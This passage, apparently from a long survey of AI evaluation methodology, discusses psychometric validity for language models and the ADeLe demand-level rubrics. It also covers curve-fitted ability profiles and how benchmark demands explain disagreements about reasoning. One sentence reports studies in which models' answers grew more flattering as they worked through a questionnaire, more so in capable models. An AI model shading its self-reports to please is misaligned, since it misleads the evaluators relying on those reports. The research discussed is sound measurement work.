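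Levin's measure avoids the problem by adding the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits. Once a tester has found a program with a sum of 30, a 10-bit program can only improve on it by finishing in fewer than 2²⁰ steps, so the tester can stop it at that point. The calculation always ends, but it may take far too long. The search takes about 16,000 steps at difficulty 14 and about a billion billion at difficulty 60.

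The calculation isn't defined for most of what people want from AI. For example, nobody has defined an acceptable legal brief precisely enough for a search procedure to recognize one. *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) extends the definition to any task a computer can run and score, but this still excludes writing a legal brief. Zhou and colleagues' rubrics are a practical substitute for the calculation.

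### A student program that passed IQ tests

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to have their systems take IQ tests, and doubted that anyone would accept soon. A program had done so eight years earlier. It was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work, with about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) report in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that it scored above the human average of 100 on some tests. It had routines for a few common question types, such as filling in a missing number or finding a prefix that completes several words, and guessed at random on the rest.

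The program also scored slightly higher than people on the C-test. This result was more awkward for universal psychometrics, because a simple program had scored well on a test with a principled measure of difficulty.

Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues explain in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* that an IQ test samples only narrow skills. People who complete number series well also tend to reason well about other things, so the series can indicate their broader ability, but that link isn't guaranteed in a program. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo object to using only question types that machines fail, because such a test would measure how human a subject is and testers would have to replace the questions every few years as AI improved.

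The generality measure is a partial answer, since it showed that the arithmetic programs were narrow. But it can show this only when the test includes easy items that a narrow system misses. A program that solved every letter series up to difficulty 12 would look perfectly general on the C-test, even if it could do nothing else. A tester would need other kinds of task to detect that it was narrow, which is why Legg and Hutter wanted to include all of them.

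### Human names for other minds' abilities

Ability scales usually have names taken from the study of people, such as "memory" or "reasoning". Such a name implies that different tests of the ability will give consistent results, but in animals or machines they may not. *Comparative psychometrics* (2018) looked at animal tests of inhibitory control, the capacity to hold back a tempting response. If the tests measured one ability, animals that did well on one test should have done well on the others, but no clear pattern emerged.

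In people, skill at completing series correlates strongly with general intelligence, and skill at arithmetic much less so. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that simple programs do well at both. We therefore can't infer from human correlations which tests would show general intelligence in a machine, or whether machines have anything of the kind.

One can reply that an ability scale requires no claim about what happens inside the subject. "Memory 4" could mean only that a system usually succeeds when a task requires it to retain a certain amount of information, however it does so. This use of the word is reasonable and can be checked. If one system gets very different results on tasks with the same rating, as the rats did in their trials, the rating doesn't reflect what makes those tasks hard for that system, and its name is misleading.

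### Does a test measure the same thing in people and machines?

In psychometrics, measurement invariance is a formal condition for comparing groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) defines it to mean that subjects with the same amount of a trait have the same chance of each test score, whichever group they belong to. Differential item functioning is a failure of this condition on a single item.

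A person and a language model can get the same score on a personality questionnaire even though the score reflects sociability only for the person. Suppose answers range from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and the items include "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", with the second scored in reverse. A moderately sociable person answers 3 to both and averages 3. A language model that agrees with everything answers 5 to both, which counts as 5 and 1, and also averages 3.

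*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave three language models the BFI-2, a standard questionnaire for five broad personality traits. The models tended to agree with opposite statements, by as much as 1.5 points. Human answers group into five blocks, one for each trait, but the models' answers did not. A standard check of whether the answers were consistent with one another still sometimes gave good results, so a tester who ran only that check could have missed the problem.

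Other studies found that scores shift with things that shouldn't matter. The same 2026 paper cites work by Salecha and colleagues, in which models' answers became more flattering as they worked through a questionnaire, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, with larger shifts in more capable models. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) compared seven other languages with English and found score differences of 5% to 20.2% on 43 of 112 subscales.

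*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* concludes that either current models lack a human kind of personality or the tests measure something else in them, and that applying the tests is futile in both cases. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked whether test scores predict behaviour, which could make them useful whatever they measure. They gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and some correlated negatively with it.

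All of these tests ask for opinions or self-descriptions. Agreeing with everything doesn't help on an ability test, where the questions have right answers. The closest evidence here on ability tests is an experiment in which people, macaques and six neural networks identified distorted pictures of objects. People and macaques always scored above 0.6 on the least distorted pictures, and none of the networks did. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, warn that the range of difficulties was small and that there were only five macaques. Still, the same distortion doesn't seem to make a picture equally hard for primates and networks.

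This kind of failure can affect comparisons more than forecasts. An evaluator can still fit a separate curve for each network and predict its success on new pictures from how distorted they are, provided the network's own results follow the scale. But if a network and a macaque both reached 3 on that scale, they might not be able to recognize the same pictures.

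## How are tasks rated by the abilities they demand?

A careful reader can judge roughly how much medical knowledge, arithmetic or logic a medical question requires, though nobody can calculate its difficulty from the length of a program that solves it. Exam designers already rate questions by this kind of judgment. The CRAS scales, which Zhou and colleagues cite as a forerunner, have five steps and cover five aspects of a question, including its complexity and abstractness. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for AI evaluation, called DeLeAn (for "demand-level annotation"), and had a language model apply them to thousands of benchmark questions. The rated collection is called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels").

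### The eighteen demands

The rubrics are based on a list of 14 general capabilities that researchers had compiled from human psychology, animal cognition and AI. In 2021 Tolan and colleagues wrote rubrics for that list to study how AI might affect jobs, but recorded only whether a task needed each capability. Zhou and colleagues replaced the yes or no with a scale from 0 (no demand) to 5+. They kept the seven capabilities that apply to text and split three of them, for example separating understanding a text from writing one, which gave eleven cognitive demands. These eleven couldn't account for success on science or humanities questions, so the group added five kinds of knowledge. It also added atypicality and volume, two "extraneous" features that make an item harder without requiring more skill or knowledge.

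The last two columns give the ratings of two items from the battery. One is about population, and the other, evidently medical, is about a 58-year-old man.

| Demand | What the item requires | Population item | Medical item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | finding particular details in the material | 0 | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | understanding text | 1 | 3 |
| Verbal expression | putting ideas into words | 1 | 1 |
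| Conceptualization, learning and abstraction | forming new concepts, generalizing from examples | 0 | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | telling what helps from what doesn't | 2 | 2 |
| Critical thinking | monitoring several lines of thought | 1 | 2 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | recognizing the limits of one's knowledge | 1 | 1 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | working out what others believe, want or feel | 0 | 0 |
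| Logical reasoning | applying rules to premises | 1 | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | working with numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | predicting how objects fit and interact | 0 | 0 |
| Applied sciences | medicine, law, engineering, business | 0 | 5 |
| Everyday knowledge | what most people in a society pick up | 1 | 0 |
| Formal sciences | mathematics, logic, computer science | 1 | 2 |
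| Natural sciences | physics, chemistry, biology | 0 | 4 |
| Social sciences and humanities | history, psychology, literature | 0 | 0 |
| Atypicality | coping with an unfamiliar kind of item | 0 | 3 |
| Volume | getting through a long piece of work | 1 | 2 |

The population item demands nothing above step 2. The medical item demands step 5 in applied science and step 4 in natural science, so a system that knows too little medicine would probably fail it even if it reasons well. But the item also requires reading and logic at step 3, so a wrong answer alone wouldn't show which ability was too weak.

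Each rubric opens with a general description of the demand, then describes the six steps and gives three example items for each. An annotator rating an item on mind modelling has 18 examples to compare it with. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally–Anne task, for example, might be at step 4 for mind modelling and step 0 for quantitative reasoning. In this task, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to predict where Sally will look. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B", "some B are C" and two similar premises might be at step 4 for logical reasoning and step 0 for mind modelling.

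Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need to finish the task, much like METR's measure of difficulty. The group included it because test designers often make a test harder by combining several easy questions into one item. Suppose an item consists of ten simple additions and earns credit only if all ten are right. A system that gets each sum right 95% of the time will pass about 60% of these items, although no single sum is harder. Without a volume rating, the failures would look like weakness in arithmetic.

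Atypicality is meant to catch memorization. It rates how unlikely it is that the item, or one like it, has appeared in textbooks, tests or on the internet. Unlike the other demands, it can change over time, because the correct rating falls as soon as somebody publishes the item. The rating is a judgement about the item's text, not the result of searching any system's training data.

A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance, from 0 to 100, that a random guess or an obvious shortcut will fail. A multiple-choice question with four options gets 75. The group doesn't count unguessability as a demand.

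### What one step means

In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues tie the steps to the number of people one would have to ask. An item is at step *l* if a sample of 10^*l* people has more than a 95% chance of including at least one who answers correctly. If each person succeeds with probability p, the chance that everyone fails is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 10^*l* times. Setting that to 5% gives the lowest success rate that meets the condition:

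p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10^*l*)

| Step | People in the sample | Implied success rate | Equivalent IQ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% | 75 |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 110 |
| 2 | 100 | 3% | 128 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 141 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 151 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.003% | 160 |

The last column restates the share of people who solved the item as the IQ which that share exceeds, as if the highest scorers were the ones who solved it.

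Whether the steps are equal depends on the unit used to measure them. Above 1, each step cuts the share of people who can solve the item roughly tenfold and lowers the log-odds of success by 2.3 to 2.4. The step from 0 to 1 lowers the log-odds by 4.0. In IQ points, the steps shrink from 34 at the bottom of the scale to 9 at the top. As with the Rasch scale, steps that are equal in a convenient unit may not be equal steps in ability.

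The group also claims that these are ratio scales, on which step 4 is twice as demanding as step 2. A ratio scale requires a true zero, but zero has two different meanings here. In the rubrics, 0 means the item doesn't require the ability at all. Under the sampling rule, 0 means about 95% of people succeed, which would also be true of many items that require a little reading or arithmetic.

The position of the second zero also depends on which population is used. If 0.03% of adults can solve one item and 3% can solve another, the items are at steps 4 and 2. In a better-educated population where ten times as many people can solve each, they drop to about steps 3 and 1, which makes the first three times as demanding as the second instead of twice. A real ratio, such as that between two lengths, wouldn't depend on who measured it.

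For the sampling rule, Zhou and colleagues write only "humans", without specifying which population. The rule makes most sense for people who already meet all the item's other demands, such as knowing the language. It can't mean everyone alive, because only about one person in five speaks English, so even the easiest English question would be above step 1. Even among people who meet the other demands, the population matters for some scales. The rubric for everyday knowledge covers what most people "in a given society" know, so a question about a famous cricketer would be near the bottom of the scale in India and far up it in Finland.

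The steps in the rubrics may not follow the rule at all. Most children pass the Sally–Anne task by about the age of five, yet under the rule only three people in 10,000 would succeed at a step-4 item. The preprint's example was informal, though, and the group said only that the task "may be" at that step. A proper check would require giving rated items to a large sample of people and comparing their success rates with the table. That is feasible for the lower steps, since about 30 of 1,000 people should answer a step-2 item correctly, but at step 5 it would take 100,000 people to get about three correct answers.

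Zhou and colleagues' steps and the human percentiles in the Levels of AGI ladder are both comparisons with people, though Zhou and colleagues contrast the two. If the most able people are always the ones who succeed, an item that only the top half can solve is at step 0.6, one for the top tenth is at 1.5, and one for the top hundredth is at 2.5. The ladder's thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles would then all fall in the lower half of the scale (ignoring that the ladder's percentiles are for skilled adults). The rubrics' advantages over the ladder are that they rate individual items and leave room above the 99th percentile.

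According to the supplement, it is disputed whether abilities have a natural scale, but some quantities related to cognition, such as size and time, do have one. Time has a true zero, but the volume rating uses the logarithm of time, whose zero depends on the unit. Measured in minutes, tasks of 10 and 100 minutes have base-10 logarithms of 1 and 2, so the second looks twice as large. Measured in seconds, the same tasks have logarithms of about 2.8 and 3.8, so the second looks only about 1.4 times as large.

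The ratings are best treated as an order whose steps are only roughly sized. The group's main predictor can still use them, because it depends only on whether each rating is above or below certain thresholds, but they can't support a claim that one system has twice the reasoning ability of another.

### One annotator for 16,108 items

ADeLe contains 16,108 text items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks come from AI conferences held in 2024. Rating every item on 18 demands takes 289,944 judgements, far too many to pay people for, so the group had OpenAI's GPT-4o make them using the rubrics. The project is now collaborative, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, and outside researchers can apply the rubrics to their own benchmarks.

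To find out whether the scales make sense to people, Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample of items. They measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance expected from random ratings)

The index of agreement between raters is 1 minus the variance of their ratings divided by the variance of random choices, which is about 2.9 for six steps. If five people rate an item 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, the index is 0.90. If the last person says 4 instead, it is 0.76. The five raters' index averaged 0.83 across the 18 demands and ranged from 0.70 to 0.91. Researchers generally regard 0.7 as good, so people using the rubrics tend to give ratings within one step of each other.

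The five raters then worked towards a consensus using the Delphi method, in which raters revise their answers after seeing the others' answers. The preprint reports an average agreement of 0.86 between this consensus and GPT-4o's ratings, but it calls this figure r_WG in one passage and a Spearman correlation in another. If it is r_WG, GPT-4o and the consensus typically differed by a little less than one step. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the items, so it would be 1 even if GPT-4o rated every item a full step too high.

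A constant error of that kind would barely affect forecasts, because measured abilities would shift by the same amount. But it would undermine any statement about how many people could solve a step-3 item. Errors that vary with the kind of item are worse, because they would also make the forecasts unreliable.

Agreement also doesn't make the ratings correct. Zhou and colleagues say that the ratings have no ground truth and that people aren't a gold standard, so they also test the ratings by how well they predict success. The group used DeepSeek-V3 and the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as annotators too, which can reveal quirks particular to GPT-4o but is less likely to expose mistakes that language models share because they learned from similar text.

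The group values automatic rating partly because it is stable and reproducible, and partly because it will improve as language models do. These advantages conflict, because if a better annotator changes the ratings, old and new ability profiles are no longer on the same scale. Evaluators could link the two sets of ratings through shared items, as testers link two exams.

### Do the demands overlap?

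Zhou and colleagues call two of the eighteen demands redundant if nobody could write an item that is high on one and low on the other. Most pairs of demands have low or moderate correlations across the battery. Only two correlations exceed 0.8, and they link the demand for conceptualization, learning and abstraction to metacognition and to logical reasoning. Items that demand everyday knowledge tend to have low ratings for logical and quantitative reasoning.

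Ratings with a correlation of 0.8 can still differ on some items, and the group attributes much of the overlap to the benchmarks' choice of questions. Few test designers write items that combine hard logic with trivial content. The model that rates the items may also contribute, because it might raise several ratings at once when it judges an item hard overall. Human raters are prone to a similar halo effect, in which a good or bad overall impression affects every separate score. New items that are high on one demand and low on the rest would help separate these explanations.

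### What benchmarks turn out to measure

Zhou and colleagues use the ratings to test whether a benchmark measures what its designers say it does. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its items cover only a narrow range of the demand it is supposed to measure, and it lacks specificity if its items also make high demands of other kinds.

Both faults appear in well-known tests. The Civil Service Examination questions in AGIEval are supposed to measure logical reasoning, but they also place considerable demands on almost every other ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. The reasoning section of LiveBench has a similar problem. TimeQA and TimeDial, two tests of reasoning about time, have uniformly low demands and may be too easy. By contrast, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, covers a wide range of steps on many of the demand scales.

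The battery as a whole also has gaps. On many demands, the ratings form one cluster at zero and another around steps 3 and 4, where items best separated the leading models of the time. Most items demand no social or spatial reasoning. Only about 300 items were usable for measuring mind modelling, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution about the results.

Studies disagree about whether language models can reason partly because their tests make uneven demands. According to Microsoft, tests labelled "reasoning" range from basic problem-solving to items that combine advanced logic, abstraction and specialist knowledge. The same model can score above 90% on the easier tests and below 15% on the harder ones. Two studies that seem to contradict each other may therefore have tested different parts of the same characteristic curve.

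An item can still be a good test of one ability when it also demands another. Suppose an item requires logic at step 4 and knowledge at step 2. It tests logic cleanly in a system with knowledge at 5, which has more than enough knowledge for the item, but it mostly tests knowledge in a system with knowledge at 1. Whether a benchmark is specific therefore depends partly on which systems take it, so evaluators should read its demand profile alongside those systems' abilities.

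The verdicts also depend on which demands have a rubric. The 18 rubrics can show that TimeQA requires little logic or arithmetic, but none of them is about time, so they cannot directly show whether its questions cover a wide range of temporal reasoning. An evaluator who cared about that ability would have to write a nineteenth rubric, which the group encourages.

### Are language models good judges of difficulty?

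*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, July 2026) gives a reason to doubt automatic ratings. The researchers asked language models to predict the difficulty of 1,443 multiple-choice questions from the text. The questions came from a college admission test of reading and writing, and each had a known difficulty of easy, medium or hard.

The researchers scored the predictions by quadratic weighted kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measure penalizes calling a hard item easy four times as much as calling it medium. GPT-4.1 scored highest among the large language models, at 0.578. ConvBERT, a much smaller and older kind of language model trained on about 1,000 of the labelled questions, scored 0.625.

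The newest models were the worst at recognizing hard questions. The test set had 217 questions, 65 of them hard. GPT-5 labelled 37 of the hard ones easy and the rest medium. GPT-5.4 labelled only three of them hard and also rated 92% of the medium questions as easy. GPT-5 scored lower with more reasoning, dropping from 0.41 with minimal effort to about 0.2 with medium or high effort. Wang and colleagues suspect a "curse of knowledge", meaning that a model that finds every question easy can't tell which ones students will struggle with. When they told GPT-4.1 to answer as a weak student, it became much better at spotting hard questions.

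GPT-4o, which rated the ADeLe battery, had mixed results at identifying hard items. On the test set with default settings, it scored 0.53 on a measure that rewards finding hard items and penalizes false alarms, higher than any of the other eight GPT models. In a separate experiment with 1,338 of the questions, it scored 0.06 on the same measure, and judgements that vary this much between set-ups are a poor basis for a scale.

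But these models gave one overall label for how hard students would find a question, while GPT-4o, the ADeLe annotator, rated each demand separately using a written description of every step on its scale. Giving the models a few labelled questions helped GPT-5 slightly and made GPT-4.1 worse, so examples alone don't explain the difference.

The two scales also differ in how finely they separate questions. Under the sampling rule, a question that 90% of people answer correctly is at step 0.1, and one that 30% answer correctly is at step 0.9. On a school exam, the first would be easy and the second hard, yet they are less than one step apart. An annotator could therefore rate demands accurately to within a step and still fail to tell easy exam questions from hard ones. For the same reason, whole-number ratings are too coarse to predict which questions on an ordinary exam a system will miss,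 if the system finds the same questions hard as students do.

An earlier study offers some support for rating demands instead of overall difficulty. Yi and colleagues sorted 263 mathematics questions from a college entrance exam into three difficulty levels with 81% accuracy, while GPT-4.1 reached 62% on the reading and writing questions. Yi's team used eight features of each question, including its reasoning steps, the complexity of its calculations and the knowledge it required. These features are close to what the DeLeAn rubrics cover. Wang and colleagues think the features may explain the better result, though the subject may also have mattered, since the steps of a mathematics problem are easier to count than the reasons a passage is confusing.

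The study most strongly challenges the expectation that ratings will improve as language models do, because GPT-5.4 rated overall difficulty less accurately than GPT-4.1. If the curse of knowledge also affects demand ratings, a stronger annotator would rate the hardest items too low, mixing them with easier ones. The upper steps of the scale, which evaluators most need for measuring the best systems, would then be harder to tell apart. Researchers could test this by having GPT-4o and a newer model rate the same items with the full rubrics and comparing both with the human consensus.

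## How is a system's ability profile read from its results?

Once items have demand ratings, an evaluator can give the items to a system and see how its success rate falls as each demand rises. Many items, like the medical one in the ADeLe battery, make several high demands at once, which makes the effect of each demand harder to see.

Ideally, the evaluator would vary one demand and hold the other 17 at zero, but few items involve only one demand. Testing every combination of demands is also infeasible, because six steps on each of 18 scales give about 100 trillion combinations.

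### Sorting the items

As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues measure an ability at a given step using every item with that rating on the ability's own scale and no higher rating on any other. The population item has a 2 for identifying relevant information and nothing above 2, so it counts at step 2 of that scale. The medical item also has a 2 on that scale, but it has higher ratings on others, so it counts only towards applied science, at step 5.

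The rule leaves no items at step 0, because an item whose highest rating was 0 would demand nothing, and very few at step 1. For knowledge of natural science, it keeps 3,785 of the 16,108 items: 57 at step 2, 663 at step 3, 2,366 at step 4 and 699 at step 5.

### Fitting the curve

The group then plots the system's success rate at each step and fits a falling S-curve to the points:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(slope × (demand − position)))

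The curve's position is the demand level at which the system has a 50% chance of success. A steep slope means the demand separates the system's successes from its failures well.

Steps with at least 100 items have equal weight in the fit, and steps with fewer items have less. The group also adds an artificial point with zero success at step 20 and gives it half of the total weight. Zero success is a plausible guess because, under the sampling rule for the steps, one would need 10²⁰ people to find somebody who could solve an item at that step, far more than have ever lived.

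For Llama-3.1-405B, the natural-science curve gives an ability of 4.3, even in the thought experiment with 500 copies of each step-5 item. Nearly all the items on that padded test are at step 5, so the system's average below 40% implies a success rate below 40% at that step. To average 62% on the original items, it must have got at least two-thirds of the easier ones right. The ability stays at 4.3 because the copies change neither the success rate at step 5 nor that step's weight. If every item had equal weight instead, the 349,500 copies would largely determine the fit and could move the curve. Even under the group's weighting rule, duplicating the 57 items at step 2 would raise that step's weight and might shift the ability slightly.

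The artificial point, an assumed success rate of zero at step 20, matters most for systems that the battery barely challenges. If a system succeeds on 80% of items at every step from 2 to 5, its results show no decline, so the location of the 50% point depends on the assumed zero. A least-squares fit with the group's weights gives this system an ability of about 8. With the zero at step 10 instead, the same results give about 6.

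### Area and even odds

Zhou and colleagues define ability as the area under the curve from step 0 upwards, much as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues defined capability in their work on generality. If a system always succeeded up to step 4 and never beyond it, the area would be a rectangle 4 wide and 1 high, giving an ability of 4. Smoothing the edge into an S-curve removes as much area to the left of step 4 as it adds to the right, so ability stays at about 4, which is also the step where the system succeeds 50% of the time. This holds only if the system almost always succeeds at step 0. Otherwise, the area is larger than the 50% point.

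| 50% point | Slope | Success at step 0 | Area (ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 99.97% | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 88% | 4.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 1.95 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.63 |

The last system has less than a 50% chance of success at every level of demand, yet its ability is above zero. The group wanted this because a negative ability makes no sense on a ratio scale. Early language models can have low starting points because they often fail to follow the instructions, even when the question is trivial. For such systems, "ability" no longer means the demand at which the chance of success is 50%.

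Guessing can inflate a system's measured ability because the curves have no guessing floor and the slicing rule ignores unguessability. If every item were multiple-choice with four options, a system that chose at random would score 25% at each step, and the fit would give it an ability between 2 and 3. The real battery mixes open questions with multiple-choice ones, some with ten options, so the inflation should be smaller, but it will vary with the kinds of question used for each curve.

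### Fifteen profiles

Zhou and colleagues drew profiles of 15 language models, all released before the March 2025 preprint. Six came from OpenAI, from the early Babbage-002 (10% of the battery correct) to o1 (84%). Five were Meta's Llama models, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. The other four were small Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled (trained on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1). The reasoning models in this set, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are o1, o1-mini and the four distilled models.

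Knowledge mostly increased with model size, and the small and distilled models had little. The reasoning models were clearly better at logic and arithmetic, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and at mind modelling. On the last two scales, they still had some success at the highest levels, and some had abilities above 5, while the other models generally levelled off around step 4. Even the distilled model with 7 billion parameters showed these gains. The exception was spatial reasoning, where the small distilled models did badly, and the group suggests that it may need both size and explicit reasoning.

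The mind modelling result is the most surprising and has the weakest support, since only 13 of its few hundred items are at step 5. The supplement reports that the 95% confidence interval at that step is 17 percentage points wide on average. That looks too narrow, because the usual formula gives a width of 54 points for 13 items at a true success rate of 50%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either. The reasoning models also differ from the others in training data and developer, and the set has no ordinary Qwen model to compare with the distilled ones. A better test would run one model on the same items with its reasoning switched on and off.

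The group also plotted ability against model size. In both the Llama and the Qwen families, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on nearly every scale. Accuracy also flattened, rising only from 64.5% for the Llama model with 90 billion parameters to 68.3% for the one with 405 billion. But accuracy can flatten because it can't exceed 100%, or because some of the answer keys are wrong. Ability has no such upper limit, so its flattening is better evidence that increasing model size was helping less.

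None of the 15 is a current system. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, published on the forum LessWrong, follows the abilities over time and finds almost only straight-line trends, with no sign that the pace has changed. Because the volume scale is logarithmic, a straight line on it means that the length of task a system can handle multiplies by a constant factor each year, as METR's time horizon does. Ho and colleagues, by contrast, found that progress on their capability scale sped up in 2024. The battery may be unable to resolve this disagreement, because it has no item rated above step 5 and so measures the strongest models poorly. The trends also leave out Claude and cover only text questions answered without tools.

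### "Can language models reason?"

Studies may disagree about whether language models can reason because their benchmarks place uneven demands on the models. To check, Zhou and colleagues applied their rubrics to those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Typical step on the reasoning scales | Other main demands | What people concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | about 1 | few | models can reason |
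| MATH500 | 2–3 | formal mathematics | models can reason |
| GPQA Diamond | about 3 | expert scientific knowledge | models can reason |
| OlymMATH, hard set | mostly 4 | formal mathematics | models reason poorly |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4–5 | formal mathematics, volume, atypicality | models reason poorly |

High scores came from items with low or middling reasoning demands, and many of the low scores came from items with demands near the top of the scale. GPQA Diamond's label is also misleading. AI developers cite the benchmark as evidence of reasoning, but it is harder than the full GPQA set because it demands more knowledge, and its reasoning ratings are slightly lower.

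The distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 61.8% on the easy set of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard one. The group attributes the drop to the shift of items from step 3 to step 4, where this model's curve is steepest. A much stronger or weaker model might lose less than ten points. The shift explains the direction of the drop, but the size is harder to explain, because the model's odds of success fell more than tenfold while the typical reasoning rating rose by one step at most. Volume, atypicality and the metacognitive demands also rose a little, and they may have contributed more than the group allows. Whole-number ratings could also hide large differences between items at the same step.

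The best-known negative claim comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models' success collapsed as puzzles grew. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs one at a time. Zhou and colleagues found that as the puzzles grew, their reasoning ratings stayed in the middle of the scale while their volume ratings rose. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so success can collapse even if a system's skill at choosing each move stays the same. A system that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish 88% of puzzles with 7 discs, 36% with 10 and under 2% with 12.

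A critic could argue that carrying out a long procedure without slips is part of reasoning, and that the rubrics just use another name for it. That is a question of definition, which can't be settled with the ratings. The ratings also explain the published scores only after the fact. To show that volume caused the collapse, researchers would have to lengthen the puzzles while holding the reasoning demands fixed, then vary the reasoning demands while holding the length fixed.

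### What the abilities still depend on

Llama's 4.3 comes only from Llama's own answers, so unlike an item response estimate, it doesn't depend on which other models were tested. Factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind benchmark scores, has the same weakness as item response theory. One team found three factors behind language models' scores, and soon afterwards another found a single general factor. Zhou and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the teams had sampled different models. The project's *ADELE technical blog* recommends defining a moderate number of abilities in advance instead of extracting them afterwards, on the theory that all cognitive tasks draw on a common set of abilities.

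However, the measured abilities depend on the items. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of meeting a logic demand at step 4 and a 30% chance of meeting a knowledge demand at step 4. If the step-4 logic items in one battery need little knowledge, the system solves 90% of them. If those in another battery also need knowledge at step 4, and strength in logic can't make up for missing knowledge, it solves only 27%. The slicing rule accepts both kinds of item, because it excludes only items whose other demands are higher than the logic demand. The two batteries would therefore give the same system different logic abilities, even if every item were rated correctly. According to the supplement, the method depends on how the demands correlate in the battery, and impure items may make the curves poorly calibrated.

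Such ties are common. The item counts printed on the 18 curves add up to about 50,000, roughly three times the size of the battery, so each item contributes to about three abilities on average. A single failure can lower three curves at once, and a real weakness in formal mathematics can also look like a weakness in logic.

To try a smaller battery, the group identified items whose demand profiles were close to those of their ten nearest neighbours and randomly removed 90% of them, which left 6,179 items. The 15 profiles barely changed, which suggests that near-duplicate items had little effect on them. However, the remaining items came from the same 20 benchmarks and had similar distributions of demands, so estimating the profiles again from wholly different benchmarks would be a harder test.

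### Abilities above the top step

An ability can exceed 5 even though the ratings stop at "5+", because the fitted curve continues past the last data point. If a system still solves well over half of the items at step 5, its 50% point falls between step 5 and the artificial zero at step 20, a range with no items. Even step 5 has few items, with 51 for quantitative reasoning, 19 for attention and one for verbal expression. An ability of 6 or 7 therefore shows that a system is beyond the battery's range, but not how far beyond.

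Zhou and colleagues propose keeping the current rubrics and adding a second set, running from 5 to 10+, for items that the first set rates 5+. They think a single rubric from 0 to 10 would be too difficult for even the best annotators to use. New items could come from less adversarial versions of tests such as Humanity's Last Exam.

The group wants the extended scales to remain compatible with the old ones, and it expects old systems to keep roughly their old abilities, since they would fail nearly all of the new items. That seems right for weak systems, but for strong ones the current top step may mix items of different difficulty. Suppose half the items there belong at step 5, where a system solves 50%, and half belong at step 7, where it solves 20%. On the old battery, the system scores 35% at step 5. After the second rubric separates the items, it scores 50% at step 5 and 20% at step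 7, and its curve moves to the right. Evaluators would have to recalculate the strong systems' old profiles before comparing them with new ones.

The steps also become less meaningful towards the top of the scale. Under the sampling rule, step 10 corresponds to a sample of ten billion people, which is more than are alive.

### Inferring all the abilities together

Slicing ignores the information an item provides about any demand below its highest one. Burden and colleagues used another method, based on "measurement layouts", in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023). The evaluator writes down a model of how abilities and demands combine to produce success, starts with a range of possible values for each ability, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each value after every result.

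In a made-up case, a system's logic is either 3 or 5 and its knowledge either 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. It meets a demand below its ability 90% of the time and a demand above it 10% of the time, and it passes an item only if it meets every demand. It first fails an item that needs logic at 4 and knowledge at 2, then passes one that needs only knowledge at 2.

| | Chance that logic is 5 | Chance that knowledge is 3 |
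|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After the failure | 37% | 37% |
| After the success | 22% | 84% |

The failure counts equally against both abilities, because either could have caused it. The success then suggests that knowledge was sufficient, which makes weak logic the more likely cause of the failure. The evaluator can then forecast the result on a new item by averaging the chance of success over the four combinations, weighted by their probabilities. For another item that needs logic at 4 and knowledge at 2, the forecast is a 19% chance of success.

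A measurement layout can use items that demand several abilities at once, and it shows how uncertain each ability estimate is. If every item in a battery made the same demands on logic and knowledge, the probabilities would stay spread over several explanations, whereas slicing would still return two definite numbers. However, the evaluator has to decide in advance how the abilities combine. Wrongly assuming that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, for example, would distort every estimate.

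Burden and colleagues applied the method to a narrower set of abilities, such as navigation and vision. Zhou and colleagues object that the method is hard to scale up because experts must build the cognitive model and rate the items. Their own rubrics remove much of the rating work, since a language model can now supply the ratings. They also mention a similar method as one way to turn profiles into forecasts, though they prefer assessors.

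## How well do demand ratings predict success on new tasks?

An assessor estimates the link between demands and success from a system's past results, so no expert has to specify how the system's abilities combine. Zhou and colleagues built three kinds of assessor for their 15 language models and compared the assessors' forecasts on increasingly novel tasks.

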